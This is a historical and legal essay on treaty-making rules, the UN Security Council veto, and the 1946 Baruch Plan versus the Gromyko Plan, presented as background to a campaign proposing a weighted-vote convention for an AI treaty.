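# The veto in the 1946 Baruch Plan and the proposal for a weighted-vote convention on AI

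## How states adopt treaties and where a veto can arise

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. A veto is the power of one state to stop a decision that the others support. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, a proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority whose penalties no great power could veto, and the Soviet Union refused it. A campaign group, the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, now wants states to write a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) in a convention with weighted votes, so that no single state can block the text. Both proposals raise the question of whether a voting rule can stop a powerful state from blocking a treaty.

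Whether a state can block a treaty depends on when it tries. The rule for making decisions changes several times between the decision to negotiate a treaty and the first penalty for breaking it, which can be years apart.

### From mandate to amendment

Most of the default rules for treaties are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which itself went through the usual sequence of steps. The UN General Assembly called a conference through resolutions of December 1966 and December 1967. Delegates met in Vienna in the spring of 1968 and the spring of 1969, adopted the text on 22 May 1969 and opened it for signature the next day. The Convention entered into force on 27 January 1980.

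A negotiation begins with a mandate, in which states, or an organisation they belong to, decide who will meet and what they will write. Each government then gives its delegates "full powers", a document that names the people who may negotiate, adopt or sign on its behalf. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers do not need this document. If anyone else acts without authority, the act has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. Delegates without their governments' authority can therefore draft a text but cannot adopt a treaty.

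Adoption, in the United Nations' *Glossary of terms relating to Treaty Actions*, is the formal act that settles the form and content of the text. It binds no state by itself. Article 9 of the Vienna Convention contains two rules for it. Ordinarily all the states that took part in drawing up the text must consent, which gives each of them a veto over the text. At an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. (When states adopt a treaty inside an existing organisation, that organisation's own rules come first.)

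Under the default conference rule, no single state can veto the text of a treaty already. Delegates can bring the veto back by choosing consensus, or they can choose to weight votes by population or wealth. Either change requires the support of two-thirds of the states, with one vote each, so a plan for weighted votes would need many small countries to agree to give up their equal say.

The next step is signature, which can express a state's full consent if the treaty allows it, but states usually sign major treaties subject to ratification. A state that has signed subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join.

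Ratification is a state's formal consent to be bound by a treaty. A state may attach a reservation, which excludes or changes a provision for that state alone, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation conflicts with the treaty's purpose. Domestic politics often decides whether a state ratifies. James (2024), in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, a history of the UN veto, recounts how the League of Nations, the UN's forerunner, lost its main proponent at ratification. President Woodrow Wilson had proposed the League, but the treaty won a majority in the US Senate without reaching the required two-thirds, and the United States never joined.

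A treaty becomes law for the states that ratified it when it enters into force. Under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention, the negotiating states may set any condition for this, usually a minimum number of ratifications or ratification by listed states. If they set none, the treaty enters into force only once every negotiating state has consented to be bound, so each of them has a veto even if the text was adopted by a two-thirds vote.

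A treaty in force binds its parties, which must perform it in good faith. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it creates no obligations for an outside state without that state's consent, which Article 35 requires to be express and in writing. As an exception, a treaty rule that becomes customary law can also bind outside states, but a state cannot make a rule customary by winning a vote at a conference.

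The general law of treaties offers little help with enforcement. If one party commits a serious breach, the others may suspend or end the treaty, but that helps little if the aim was to restrain the offender. Inspections, fines or sanctions need an institution, and the treaty must specify how that institution votes. Amending a treaty is like adopting one on a smaller scale. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, every party may take part in negotiating a change, and the change does not bind a party that declines it.

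### The veto in the Security Council

The best-known veto in international politics applies at the enforcement stage. Under the United Nations Charter of 1945, the Security Council has primary responsibility for peace, and all UN members agree to carry out its decisions. It can order economic sanctions and authorise military force. Five of its fifteen members hold permanent seats: China, France, Russia (which took over the Soviet seat), the United Kingdom and the United States.

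Article 27 of the Charter gives each permanent member of the Security Council a veto, though it doesn't use that word. Procedural decisions need nine votes out of fifteen. All other decisions need nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", so a single permanent member can defeat them by voting no. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council is trying to settle that dispute peacefully. This duty does not cover decisions on sanctions or force, so a permanent member can block enforcement against itself.

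The Council's practice has narrowed the rule in two ways. An abstention or absence does not count as a veto, and James gives the example of June and July 1950, when the Council passed its resolutions on the Korean War while the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings. A permanent member also cannot veto a procedural decision. *Article 27*, a United Nations study of the Council's early voting, records a case from July 1946, when Canada asked to join the discussion of the UN Atomic Energy Commission's first report. The Soviet Union voted against the request and argued that the matter was not procedural, but the Council let Canada take part by nine votes to one.

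The great powers developed this rule from that of the League of Nations, where almost everyone had a veto. The League's Council and Assembly could decide only if every member at the meeting agreed, up to 15 states in the Council and 58 in the Assembly. When Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, it could veto a resolution condemning it. An American memorandum of December 1943 proposed a narrower veto for the new organisation. One of its options for disputes and the use of force was to require unanimity among the four permanent members then planned, with any party to the dispute abstaining.

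The Soviet Union accepted the unanimity rule but objected to making permanent members abstain when they were parties to a dispute. In September 1944 its ambassador, Andrei Gromyko, insisted that they keep their veto even then, and the talks at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington ended without agreement on voting. American leaders also had doubts about abstention. James cites a memorandum of January 1945 in which President Franklin Roosevelt worried that a quarrel between the United States and Mexico might come before the Council and the United States would have no vote.

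Roosevelt, Winston Churchill and Joseph Stalin settled the matter at Yalta in February 1945. The American diplomat Charles Bohlen's minutes for 6 February, reproduced on the web page *Malta & Crimea Conferences (ARGONAUT)*, record their reasons. The American proposal required the permanent members to be unanimous on all economic and military enforcement, but let other states bring complaints and be heard. Churchill reasoned that China could then ask for Hong Kong back, but Britain could veto any action by the Council. Stalin worried more about a split among the three powers, and recalled that the League had expelled the Soviet Union in December 1939 at British and French instigation. On 7 February, according to the U.S. State Department's *Bohlen Collection*, his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, accepted the formula because it "fully guaranteed the unity of the Great Powers" in keeping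 the peace.

Smaller states opposed the veto at the San Francisco conference, which met from April to June 1945 to finish the Charter. New Zealand complained that the Yalta formula was unclear and asked the sponsoring governments exactly which decisions it covered. *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (Forde and Evatt, 1945), a cable home from the Australian delegation, reported that only Britain responded at first. Herbert Evatt, the Australian foreign minister, could accept a veto over the use of force, since the big powers would do the fighting, but he objected to a veto over discussion. The Soviet Union claimed a veto over discussion on 1 June, and Stalin gave way a few days later.

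The sponsors (the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China) did not give way on the rest. In their joint statement, they pointed out that every member of the League's Council had held a veto, so the Charter was taking this right from the other members rather than creating a new one for the permanent members. The five permanent members also could not act alone, because a decision then took seven votes out of eleven. They needed at least two elected members, and five elected members together could stop them. The sponsors' central argument was that states carrying the main burden of keeping the peace "could not be expected" to take on a duty to act on decisions they had opposed. The American senator Tom Connally was cruder. He told the delegates that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but also that they had torn up the Charter, and he ripped up his copy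 in front of them.

The committee approved the voting rule by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions. If the abstainers had voted no, the rule would have received 30 of 47 votes, or 64%, just short of two-thirds. An official report held by the National Library of New Zealand describes a later General Assembly debate in which several Spanish-American governments resented the charge that they had abstained under pressure.

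James argues, with good evidence, that the quarrel with Moscow concerned abstention and that the leaders of all four powers wanted a veto over nearly everything else. He therefore rejects the common view that Stalin was to blame for the UN veto. President Harry Truman later wrote that the Senate would not have passed any arrangement without one. James also shows that having five permanent members was partly an accident, since France at first meant to decline a permanent seat and Roosevelt for a time considered one for Brazil. Even so, he concludes that there would have been no UN without vetoes for the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union.

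The Charter also protects the veto from later majorities. Under Article 110, the Charter itself could enter into force only once all five permanent members and a majority of the other signatories had ratified it. Article 108 similarly requires that two-thirds of the General Assembly adopt an amendment and that two-thirds of all UN members, including every permanent member, ratify it. The amendment then binds all members, including ordinary members that voted against it, but any permanent member can block it by refusing to ratify.

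Article 109 provides for a general conference to review the whole Charter. Two-thirds of the Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council can call the conference, where each state has one vote and a two-thirds majority can recommend changes. No permanent member can block the conference or its recommendations, but a change takes effect only after all five permanent members have ratified it.

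According to the New Zealand report, most speakers in the Assembly debate thought that the permanent members had abused the veto, but only a few supported Cuba's proposal to revise the Charter. The report adds that the United States preferred to let experience guide the Council rather than amend the Charter hastily. UN members did amend Article 27 in the 1960s, when they enlarged the Council from eleven seats to fifteen and raised the required votes from seven to nine, but they left the five vetoes unchanged.

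### Three vetoes and a five-state treaty

A state can thus hold a veto over a treaty's text, its entry into force or its enforcement, and negotiators can remove one of these vetoes without removing the others. In a hypothetical example, five states, A to E, share a fishing ground and are negotiating a treaty to limit the catch. State A takes 40% of the fish and dislikes limits. If they must agree by consensus, A rejects the draft and they adopt no text.

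Suppose that they switch to weighted voting, a rule that gives states different numbers of votes. They share out 100 votes according to catch: 40 for A, 25 for B, 15 for C, 12 for D and 8 for E. They must also choose a threshold, the share of votes needed to pass a decision. The threshold determines the blocking share, which is the share of votes that is enough to stop one. At a threshold of 85%, anything above 15% blocks. For the fishing states:

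*Threshold 60: opponents need more than 100 − 60 = 40 votes, so A's 40 cannot block alone. Threshold 75: opponents need more than 100 − 75 = 25 votes, so A's 40 can.*

Even with the same weights, whether A has a veto over the text depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 60, A still needs only one ally to block the text, and even tiny E is enough. A state's share of the votes is therefore a poor guide to its voting power, meaning how often its vote can change the outcome.

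At a threshold of 60, the other four states adopt the text over A's objection. A can still keep the treaty from entering into force by not ratifying it if the treaty lists A among the states that must ratify, as the Charter listed the five permanent members. A can do the same if the treaty has no clause on entry into force. If A does ratify, but penalties for overfishing need the agreement of all five states, A can exceed its quota and block its own fine.

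| Veto that the five states remove | What A can still do |
|---|---|
| Over the text | Withhold a ratification that the treaty requires, or join and block penalties |
| Over entry into force | Refuse the text under a consensus rule, or join and block penalties |
| Over enforcement | Refuse the text under a consensus rule, or withhold a ratification that the treaty requires |

The vetoes also affect one another. If A expects fines it cannot block, it has more reason to use whatever power it holds at earlier stages. For example, Connally threatened in San Francisco that a great power would refuse the Charter altogether if it could not have a veto over enforcement.

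B, C, D and E could remove all three vetoes. The treaty would then enter into force among them, and no member could block fines. A could still stay out, which would not be a veto because the treaty would bind the other four. However, A would keep taking 40% or more of the fish, and the four would have to offer it enough to make joining worthwhile, pressure it from outside, or manage the stock without it.

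## The Baruch Plan and the Soviet counterproposal

Delegates signed the United Nations Charter in June 1945, six weeks before the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, so the Charter contained no special rules for atomic weapons. A few scientists had already asked for such rules. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August of a postwar arms race. By the end of 1945, groups of scientists were campaigning for "international control", meaning international regulation of atomic weapons and the materials and technology behind them.

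### From Washington to the UN Atomic Energy Commission

Governments took up the idea in Washington on 15 November 1945, when President Truman met the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, the two countries that had worked with the United States on the bomb. Their Agreed Declaration gave three reasons for international control: the bomb was destructive on a new scale, no adequate defence existed, and no nation could keep a monopoly. They offered to share basic science with all countries but held back the industrial know-how. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, explains that much of this know-how could be used for both power stations and bombs. The three leaders wanted safeguards in place before they shared it, and asked the United Nations to set up a commission to propose them.

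The Soviet Union joined a month later, when the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers met in Moscow and agreed on a draft resolution, which they published on 27 December. The Soviet side secured one important provision, that the new commission would answer to the Security Council on security matters. The General Assembly passed the resolution on 24 January 1946 without a dissenting vote.

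The resolution created the UN Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC), with twelve members: the eleven states then on the Security Council, and Canada. It was to propose ways to exchange scientific information, confine atomic energy to peaceful uses, remove atomic weapons from national armaments, and protect complying states from those that cheated. It was to work in stages, so that success in one would build confidence for the next. The UNAEC could only make recommendations, and its reports on security went to the Security Council, where any permanent member could veto action on them.

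### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

The United States had promised international control without deciding what it would look like. On 7 January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes gave the question to a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy. Acheson's committee appointed five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency. The others were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies. The consultants visited the atomic plants, worked for seven weeks and on 16 March signed what became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

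In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) first considered the most popular proposal of the time, in which states would promise not to build bombs, each state would run its own atomic industry, and international inspectors would look for cheating. They unanimously concluded that this would not be a sufficient safeguard.

The consultants' first objection was technical. Much of the work needed to build a power station is also needed to build a bomb, so an inspector at a national plant would have to judge what its owners intended. Inspectors would need to check every step from the mine onwards. A single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check the staff as well as the meters. Inspectors would also have to know as much as the people they inspected, because they could not search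 intelligently for a factory built on a principle they had never heard of. But the consultants doubted that good scientists would take a job that consisted of auditing and searching for bad faith.

They considered the human and political difficulties even more serious. Large numbers of foreigners questioning people in mines and factories would cause resentment, in the United States as much as anywhere. National rivalry would also continue, since every country would still want its own uranium and reactors. A government that suspected its neighbour of secret work would have a strong reason to begin its own.

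The consultants proposed changing what counted as a violation. If only an international agency may mine uranium, anyone else's mine is illegal, whatever the owner plans to do with the ore. Inspectors then need only find the mine, not prove what the ore is for. The same applies to plutonium plants. The consultants argued that this approach was practicable because uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, and rich deposits occurred only under special geological conditions.

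The proposed agency, the Atomic Development Authority, would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium and run the mines and refineries. It would own and operate the plants that enriched uranium or produced plutonium, which then meant taking over the American works at Oak Ridge and Hanford. It would also do all research on atomic explosives, so that no government could discover a new kind of weapon before the Authority knew what to look for.

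States and companies would keep the less dangerous work under licence, including using radioactive materials in medicine and running small research reactors. Later they could run power reactors on "denatured" fuel leased from the Authority, which would be mixed with a substance that made it unsuitable for bombs. A government could remove the substance, but only with a sizeable plant and skilled engineers. The consultants estimated that a government would need two or three years to turn the fuel from one such reactor into a few bombs. The Authority would have to make the denatured fuel in its own plants, which would generate power in the process, leaving about half of all atomic power in international hands.

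After the State Department published the report on 28 March, denaturing attracted more attention than the consultants had given it. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a State Department press release of 9 April, the public discussion raised so many questions about denaturing that General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the bomb project, called the project's leading scientists together to assess it.

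Inspection remained part of the design, but in a smaller role. The Authority's geologists would survey for uranium and need a right of access everywhere. The consultants suggested that if the Authority suspected a secret plant somewhere it had no right to enter, it should take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the government concerned to let inspectors in.

An agency that owned plutonium plants would have to put them in some country, and that country could seize them. The consultants did not think the Authority could defend its property against the host country's army, and expected a United Nations guard to be "little more than a token". They therefore wanted the charter to spread plants and stockpiles among nations. A government that seized the plants on its soil would then gain no lasting advantage, because other nations would have similar plants. In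 1946 every such plant was in the United States, and other countries could rely only on American good intentions or secret programmes of their own.

Wu reports that the consultants estimated a country would need about a year after a seizure to build enough bombs to be a serious threat. One consultant illustrated this with an imaginary ruler of Ruritania, who sends soldiers to throw the Authority's staff out of a plant. While his scientists work on a bomb, the other members go to war against him with conventional weapons and attack the plant first.

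The plan would eventually end the American monopoly, but the consultants left most of the timetable to negotiation. Control of raw materials had to come first. The United States would release information in steps, and Acheson's committee thought the first release might shorten a capable rival's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year. The committee also stressed that the plan set no date for ending American bomb production. If the scheme failed halfway, the existing plants would still be on American soil.

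The report proposed no penalties and did not discuss the veto. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb programme, describes both omissions as deliberate. James Conant, a member of Acheson's committee, had told the consultants that sanctions were a matter for the Security Council. One consultant also thought it presumptuous for technical advisers to recommend any. The consultants did suggest that the Security Council might oversee the Authority, roughly as congressional committees oversee American agencies.

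The consultants' scheme needed no voting rule for penalties because it served to warn other governments of a violation. Once a government seized a plant or opened a mine, the others could respond "alone or in concert", and a state acting alone did not need the Council's permission. The consultants expected that a serious violation would probably mean war.

### Baruch's changes to the report

On 18 March, the day after Acheson's committee sent the report to Byrnes, Truman named Bernard Baruch as the American representative on the UNAEC. Baruch was a 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents of both parties. Wu attributes the choice mainly to Baruch's standing with the public and Congress, where many members feared the administration would give away atomic secrets. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had made them more suspicious. Baruch assured the Senate Foreign Relations Committee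 in writing that there would be no treaty and no disclosure without safeguards, and its chairman promised to confirm him without a hearing.

Baruch resented the publication of the report, which he thought would reduce him to a "messenger boy", and sought assurances from Truman and Byrnes that his own views would count. His main complaint was that a warning is useful only if somebody acts on it. John Hancock, a banker on his delegation, made this argument in a memorandum on a talk with Oppenheimer at Baruch's home on 5 April. Hancock wrote that everyone had known what Germany and Japan were doing before the war, but the other countries still had not prepared. He doubted that Americans would launch an atomic attack just because a foreign nation had broken the rules.

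Acheson, Lilienthal and their colleagues unanimously opposed adding penalties when the two groups met. Lilienthal granted that the plan was only a warning device, but he and Acheson argued that absolute security was impossible. They did not think sanctions could work in the political conditions of 1946. Baruch replied that the warning might be as short as three months and that the American people should know how little that was.

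Baruch also wrote to seven senior military officers on 24 May, asking them how to outlaw war itself as well as how to control atomic energy, according to a note to Admiral William Leahy's reply. General Dwight Eisenhower and Admiral Chester Nimitz doubted that sanctions would be effective or acceptable, while General Carl Spaatz supported them. According to Wu, the officers' answers played no part in deciding the policy.

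The question about outlawing war reflected Baruch's wish to propose disarmament in all weapons, but Byrnes refused to widen the task. Wu suggests that Baruch then sought the strictest possible control of atomic energy to compensate. Byrnes's refusal also explains why the speech discusses abolishing war but does not propose it.

Truman approved the penalties and the removal of the veto over them, so the change was American policy and not a private addition by Baruch. When reporters asked Truman on 20 June whether Baruch had been told to use the Acheson report, he answered that Baruch had stated United States policy at the President's direction (Truman Library, 1946).

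### The speech of 14 June 1946

The American delegation kept its proposal secret until the UNAEC's first meeting. Two days before the meeting, Evatt cabled the Australian prime minister that he was still waiting to learn how much of the Lilienthal report the Americans would adopt (*Evatt to Chifley*, 1946).

*The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) adopted most of the Acheson–Lilienthal report's recommendations. It proposed an International Atomic Development Authority with four functions. The Authority would own or manage all atomic activities that could threaten world security, and would control, inspect and license the rest. It would also promote peaceful uses and do enough research to lead the world in atomic knowledge, since otherwise it could not recognise misuse. The plan would spread dangerous plants and stockpiles around the world, as the report had recommended.

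Baruch was less definite than the consultants about ownership. They had wanted the Authority to mine all uranium and thorium itself. Baruch asked that it bring these materials under its "dominion" and let the form of control depend on the geology and economics of each deposit. He required the Authority to fully manage plants that made bomb material in dangerous quantities and to own what they produced. He also told the delegates that the public had overestimated denaturing as a safety measure.

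The largest addition was punishment. Baruch wanted the treaty itself to fix penalties for five violations:

1. possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally;
2. illegally possessing or separating material suitable for a bomb;
3. seizing a plant or other property that belonged to the Authority or was under its licence;
4. wilfully interfering with the Authority's work;
5. creating or running a dangerous project without a licence or against its terms.

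Baruch said the penalties could be as serious as the nations wished but had to be as immediate and certain as possible. He didn't name any specific penalties. He also suggested that the United Nations could punish individuals on the principles of the Nuremberg trials, then under way against German leaders.

Baruch then turned to the Security Council veto. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", he told the Commission, meaning agreements not to develop or use atomic energy for destructive purposes. He argued that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb in twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret, and that a long debate in the Council could use up that time.

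Baruch limited his proposal to atomic cases, saying he was concerned with the veto "only as it affects this particular problem". The permanent members would keep it for invasions, civil wars, the admission of new members and every other matter to which the Charter applied it. In atomic cases the United States would give up its veto along with the others, a year after American leaders had insisted on a veto over the use of force.

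The clause removed the veto only over enforcement. It did not oblige any state to accept the treaty, and Baruch made American disclosures depend on ratification. The Soviet Union could still oppose the text, veto the UNAEC's recommendations in the Security Council or refuse to ratify. The clause covered violations of "solemn agreements" that a state that stayed out would not have made, so a permanent member would lose this veto only after agreeing to give it up.

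The American delegation addressed some of the speech's unclear points in three memoranda in July. The words "for destructive purposes" seemed narrower than the list of five violations, since a government might obstruct the Authority or run an unlicensed reactor without building a bomb. The third memorandum, of 12 July, classed all five as serious threats to peace and proposed that the Security Council decide on the response without a veto. The Authority would decide on lesser breaches, and the Council could enforce those decisions as procedural matters, which were not subject to the veto.

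Baruch did not specify what majority would replace unanimity. Atomic Archive describes his position as simple majority rule, which would mean six of the Security Council's eleven members instead of the usual seven. Under either rule, a permanent member that broke the treaty would have needed allies to escape punishment.

The Americans argued that this did not weaken the Charter, because each permanent member would give up its veto freely by joining the treaty. They also pointed to Article 51, which preserves the right of individual and collective self-defence against an armed attack. The memorandum suggested that the treaty might define "armed attack" to include some of the preparations for atomic war. States could then have acted against a violator in self-defence without waiting for a vote, so enforcement did not depend entirely on changing the Council's rules.

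### When the American bombs would go

Baruch proposed to carry out the plan in stages. States would first adopt a charter that fixed the Authority's powers and either the order of the later stages or a method for moving from one to the next. The Authority would then begin to survey the world's uranium and thorium and take control of them. The United States would hand over its atomic activities to the extent each stage required.

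The United States would give up its bombs near the end of this sequence. States would first have to agree on an adequate control system, including a renunciation of the bomb, put it "into effective operation" and set up the punishments. After that, the manufacture of bombs would stop, the parties would dispose of existing bombs as the treaty provided, and the Authority would have full information on how to produce atomic energy.

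Baruch gave no date and no test for deciding when control was effective. The first American memorandum, of 2 July, proposed that the charter specify when and on what conditions national possession of atomic weapons would become illegal, but suggested neither a date nor conditions. Truman wrote more bluntly to Baruch that month that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that the rest of the world could not arm against it.

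The importance of the open date depended on how long the American monopoly would last, and Truman's advisers disagreed about that. In 1945 Vannevar Bush, the head of wartime research, and Conant estimated that the Soviet Union would need three or four years to build a bomb. Groves thought twenty more likely. The Soviet Union sped up its programme after Hiroshima and tested a bomb in 1949, about when Bush and Conant expected. A long transition could therefore have outlasted the monopoly the United States was being asked to give up.

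### The Gromyko Plan

Andrei Gromyko, by now deputy foreign minister and the Soviet representative on the Security Council, answered on 19 June with two proposals. The first was a convention that would ban the production and use of atomic weapons. States with such weapons would destroy them within three months of the agreement, and every party would pass laws to punish violators.

Gromyko's second proposal, *Proposal concerning the organization of the work of the Commission* (Gromyko, 1946), dealt with what the UNAEC should do next. One committee would recommend ways to exchange scientific information. Another would study how to make states comply with the ban, including through sanctions. The Soviet Union thus accepted that a ban needed some supervision, but it wanted the ban before working out what the supervision would be.

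Gromyko's only direct reply to Baruch that day concerned the veto. He told the Commission that attempts to undermine the unanimity of the Security Council's permanent members were incompatible with the interests of the United Nations and that members should resist them.

The Soviet proposals appeared to leave all punishment to national courts, but on 31 July Gromyko told a private meeting of the UNAEC's control committee that this was a misinterpretation. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he said his plan presupposed international action by the Security Council, with sanctions if necessary. He also called the American emphasis on inspection greatly exaggerated, arguing that only cooperation among nations could guarantee peace. The Soviet plan therefore included international punishment, but a permanent member could veto it.

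Wu quotes Joseph Nogee, a historian of Soviet policy, who thought that Gromyko had offered "no plan at all", only a few principles and some committees. This is fair criticism of the control system, which the Soviet proposals hardly described. It is less fair to the convention, which set a deadline for destroying the American bombs. This was the point that mattered most to the Soviet Union, and Baruch's speech was less precise about it.

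| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Control of raw materials first; no date for ending bomb production | Effective control first, then the end of American bombs | Ban first, destruction of bombs within three months, control later |
| Ownership | Authority owns or leases uranium and runs dangerous plants | Authority owns or manages dangerous activities | No international ownership |
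| Inspection | A supplement to ownership | A supplement to ownership, with guaranteed access | Left to a committee |
| Punishment | None specified | Treaty penalties for five violations | National laws, with possible Security Council sanctions |
| Veto over enforcement | Not discussed | Removed for atomic violations | Kept |

Each government asked the other to take the first large risk. Gromyko's proposal required the United States to destroy its atomic weapons before anyone could check whether another country was building its own. During the later negotiations, the Soviet side recognised that a first agreement banning the bomb would not guarantee a second one on control. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory to the Authority's surveyors and give up control of its uranium while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet Union would then have to trust the Americans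 to agree that the system was working well enough for them to disarm.

The two plans also differed on what would happen if a great power cheated. If a permanent member of the Security Council joined Gromyko's convention and secretly kept or built bombs, its own courts would be responsible for punishing the officials who had carried out its policy, and it could veto any Security Council sanctions. This would have protected the United States if it had hidden part of its stockpile, or the Soviet Union if it had continued its secret programme. Baruch's clause would have removed that protection from both, although other states would still have had to be willing to enforce the penalty.

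## The votes of 1946 to 1948 and whether the veto caused the failure

States voted on the American and Soviet plans in three United Nations bodies with different rules. The UNAEC could only make recommendations, and none of its twelve members had a veto. Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council had a veto. Every state had one vote in the General Assembly, and none could block a resolution alone. The American plan won a large majority in all three bodies, but it never became a treaty.

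### The votes in order

On 13 November 1946 the UNAEC decided to report to the Security Council before the end of the year. On 5 December Baruch put forward the proposals he wanted in the report, and the members spent the second half of the month drafting it. The draft recommended a treaty with a strong system of inspection and control, and it kept Baruch's clause against the veto over enforcement.

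The UNAEC voted on its report on 30 December. The Australian delegation to the United Nations described the meeting to its government that evening in *Cablegram UN1072* (1946). Gromyko opened by saying the draft report was inconsistent with the Charter. He asked the members to set it aside and go through Baruch's proposals of 5 December item by item. The Australian delegate answered that this would throw away a fortnight's intensive work and take the UNAEC back to where it had stood in June. Poland suggested ways to reach unanimity, which the Australians considered stalling. After lunch the United States pressed for a vote, and the UNAEC approved the report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

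No state vetoed the Baruch Plan in 1946. Some accounts, including Zaidi and Dafoe's historical summary, mistakenly place this vote in the Security Council and treat the abstentions as a veto. The vote can't have taken place there, because ten votes and two abstentions make twelve, and the Council had only eleven members.

The Security Council discussed the report in February 1947. The Soviet Union had proposed amendments, and Paul Hasluck of Australia thought some of them might be acceptable. According to the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Twelfth Meeting* (1947), the record for 25 February, he advised the Council to note where members agreed and return the disputed points to the UNAEC. Warren Austin, the American delegate, also said the UNAEC had much more work to do before anyone could consider treaty plans closely. On 10 March the Council unanimously asked the UNAEC to continue its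 work and write a second report. The Soviet Union could have vetoed this request but voted for it. Its vote did not commit it to anything in the first report.

In its third report, in the spring of 1948, the UNAEC recommended suspending negotiations. They would resume when the General Assembly found that the situation had changed, or when the six sponsors of the resolution that created the UNAEC (the five permanent members and Canada) found a basis for agreement.

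On 22 June 1948 the Security Council voted on an American resolution to approve the UNAEC's reports. The UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Meeting* (1948) records nine votes in favour and two against, and states that the resolution failed because a permanent member voted against it. A US State Department note names the opponents as the Soviet Union and Ukraine, a Soviet republic with its own UN seat, and calls the Soviet vote a veto.

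General Andrew McNaughton of Canada then proposed that the Council send the reports to the General Assembly. He called this a procedural step, which no member could veto. Gromyko disagreed, and he could have blocked the resolution, because the sponsors of the Charter had declared in 1945 that a permanent member could also veto the decision on whether a question was procedural. But he said he would not put the Council through that "complicated procedure" again. The resolution passed by nine votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Ukraine abstaining.

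The Soviet veto of 22 June stopped the Council from endorsing the majority's plan, but also from suspending the talks. The defeated resolution would have approved the third report, including its advice to suspend the negotiations. The Council's president, Faris El-Khouri of Syria, therefore concluded that the Council had not accepted the suspension and that the UNAEC still had its task. Dmitry Manuilsky, the Ukrainian delegate, had opposed the resolution partly because he wanted the UNAEC to continue.

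The General Assembly voted in Paris on 4 November 1948. The UN General Assembly's *Hundred and Fifty-Seventh Plenary Meeting* (1948) shows that delegates first rejected a Soviet proposal by 40 votes to 6, with 5 abstentions, and then approved the majority's resolution by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions. That resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Reports of the Atomic Energy Commission* (1948), approved the general findings and recommendations of the first report, which the UNAEC had adopted in December 1946.

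| Date | Body | Question | For | Against | Abstaining | Could one state block it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 1946 | UNAEC | Approve the first report | 10 | 0 | 2 | No |
| 10 March 1947 | Security Council | Ask for further work | 11 | 0 | 0 | Yes, but none did |
| 22 June 1948 | Security Council | Approve the reports | 9 | 2 | 0 | Yes, and the Soviet Union did |
| 22 June 1948 | Security Council | Send the reports to the Assembly | 9 | 0 | 2 | Disputed |
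| 4 November 1948 | General Assembly | Soviet proposal | 6 | 40 | 5 | No |
| 4 November 1948 | General Assembly | Approve the majority plan | 40 | 6 | 4 | No |

### Gromyko's objections

Gromyko raised three main objections on 30 December 1946: the report did not place atomic control within the Security Council system, its proposals on the veto amounted to a revision of the Charter, and a ban on atomic weapons should come first. He expanded on them in a long speech on 14 February 1947, which the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947) prints in full.

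The objection about the Security Council concerned the wording of the American proposals. On 14 December 1946 the General Assembly had called for a control system "within the framework of the Security Council", but the American proposals put it "within the framework of the United Nations". Gromyko told the Council that this difference was probably not accidental. The Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, and a control body placed elsewhere in the United Nations might not answer to the Council.

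Gromyko argued that the report was incompatible with Article 27 of the Charter, which requires the permanent members to agree on sanctions. He accepted that violators should be punished, if necessary with sanctions, but insisted that the Council decide on sanctions under its existing rules. He also complained that the clause assumed the great powers would be the first to cheat, and said that it would spread suspicion among them.

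He was partly right about the law. Only an amendment ratified by all five permanent members can change Article 27, and the Americans had suggested in July 1946 that the Council itself decide on penalties without a veto. However, the permanent members could have promised in the treaty not to vote against such penalties, or given the decision to another body. Eduardo Zuleta Ángel of Colombia proposed something similar on 25 February 1947, when he called for a convention within the limits of the Charter that would create an authority with enough power to enforce the agreement. He saw the convention as a supplement to the Charter, needed because the Charter's drafters had not known about the bomb.

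In the same speech, Gromyko accepted that the control body could decide on control and inspection under its own rules, by majority vote in appropriate cases. Manuilsky likewise told the General Assembly in 1948 that once the control commission existed, no power could use its veto to obstruct control measures. The remaining dispute about the veto therefore mainly concerned punishment.

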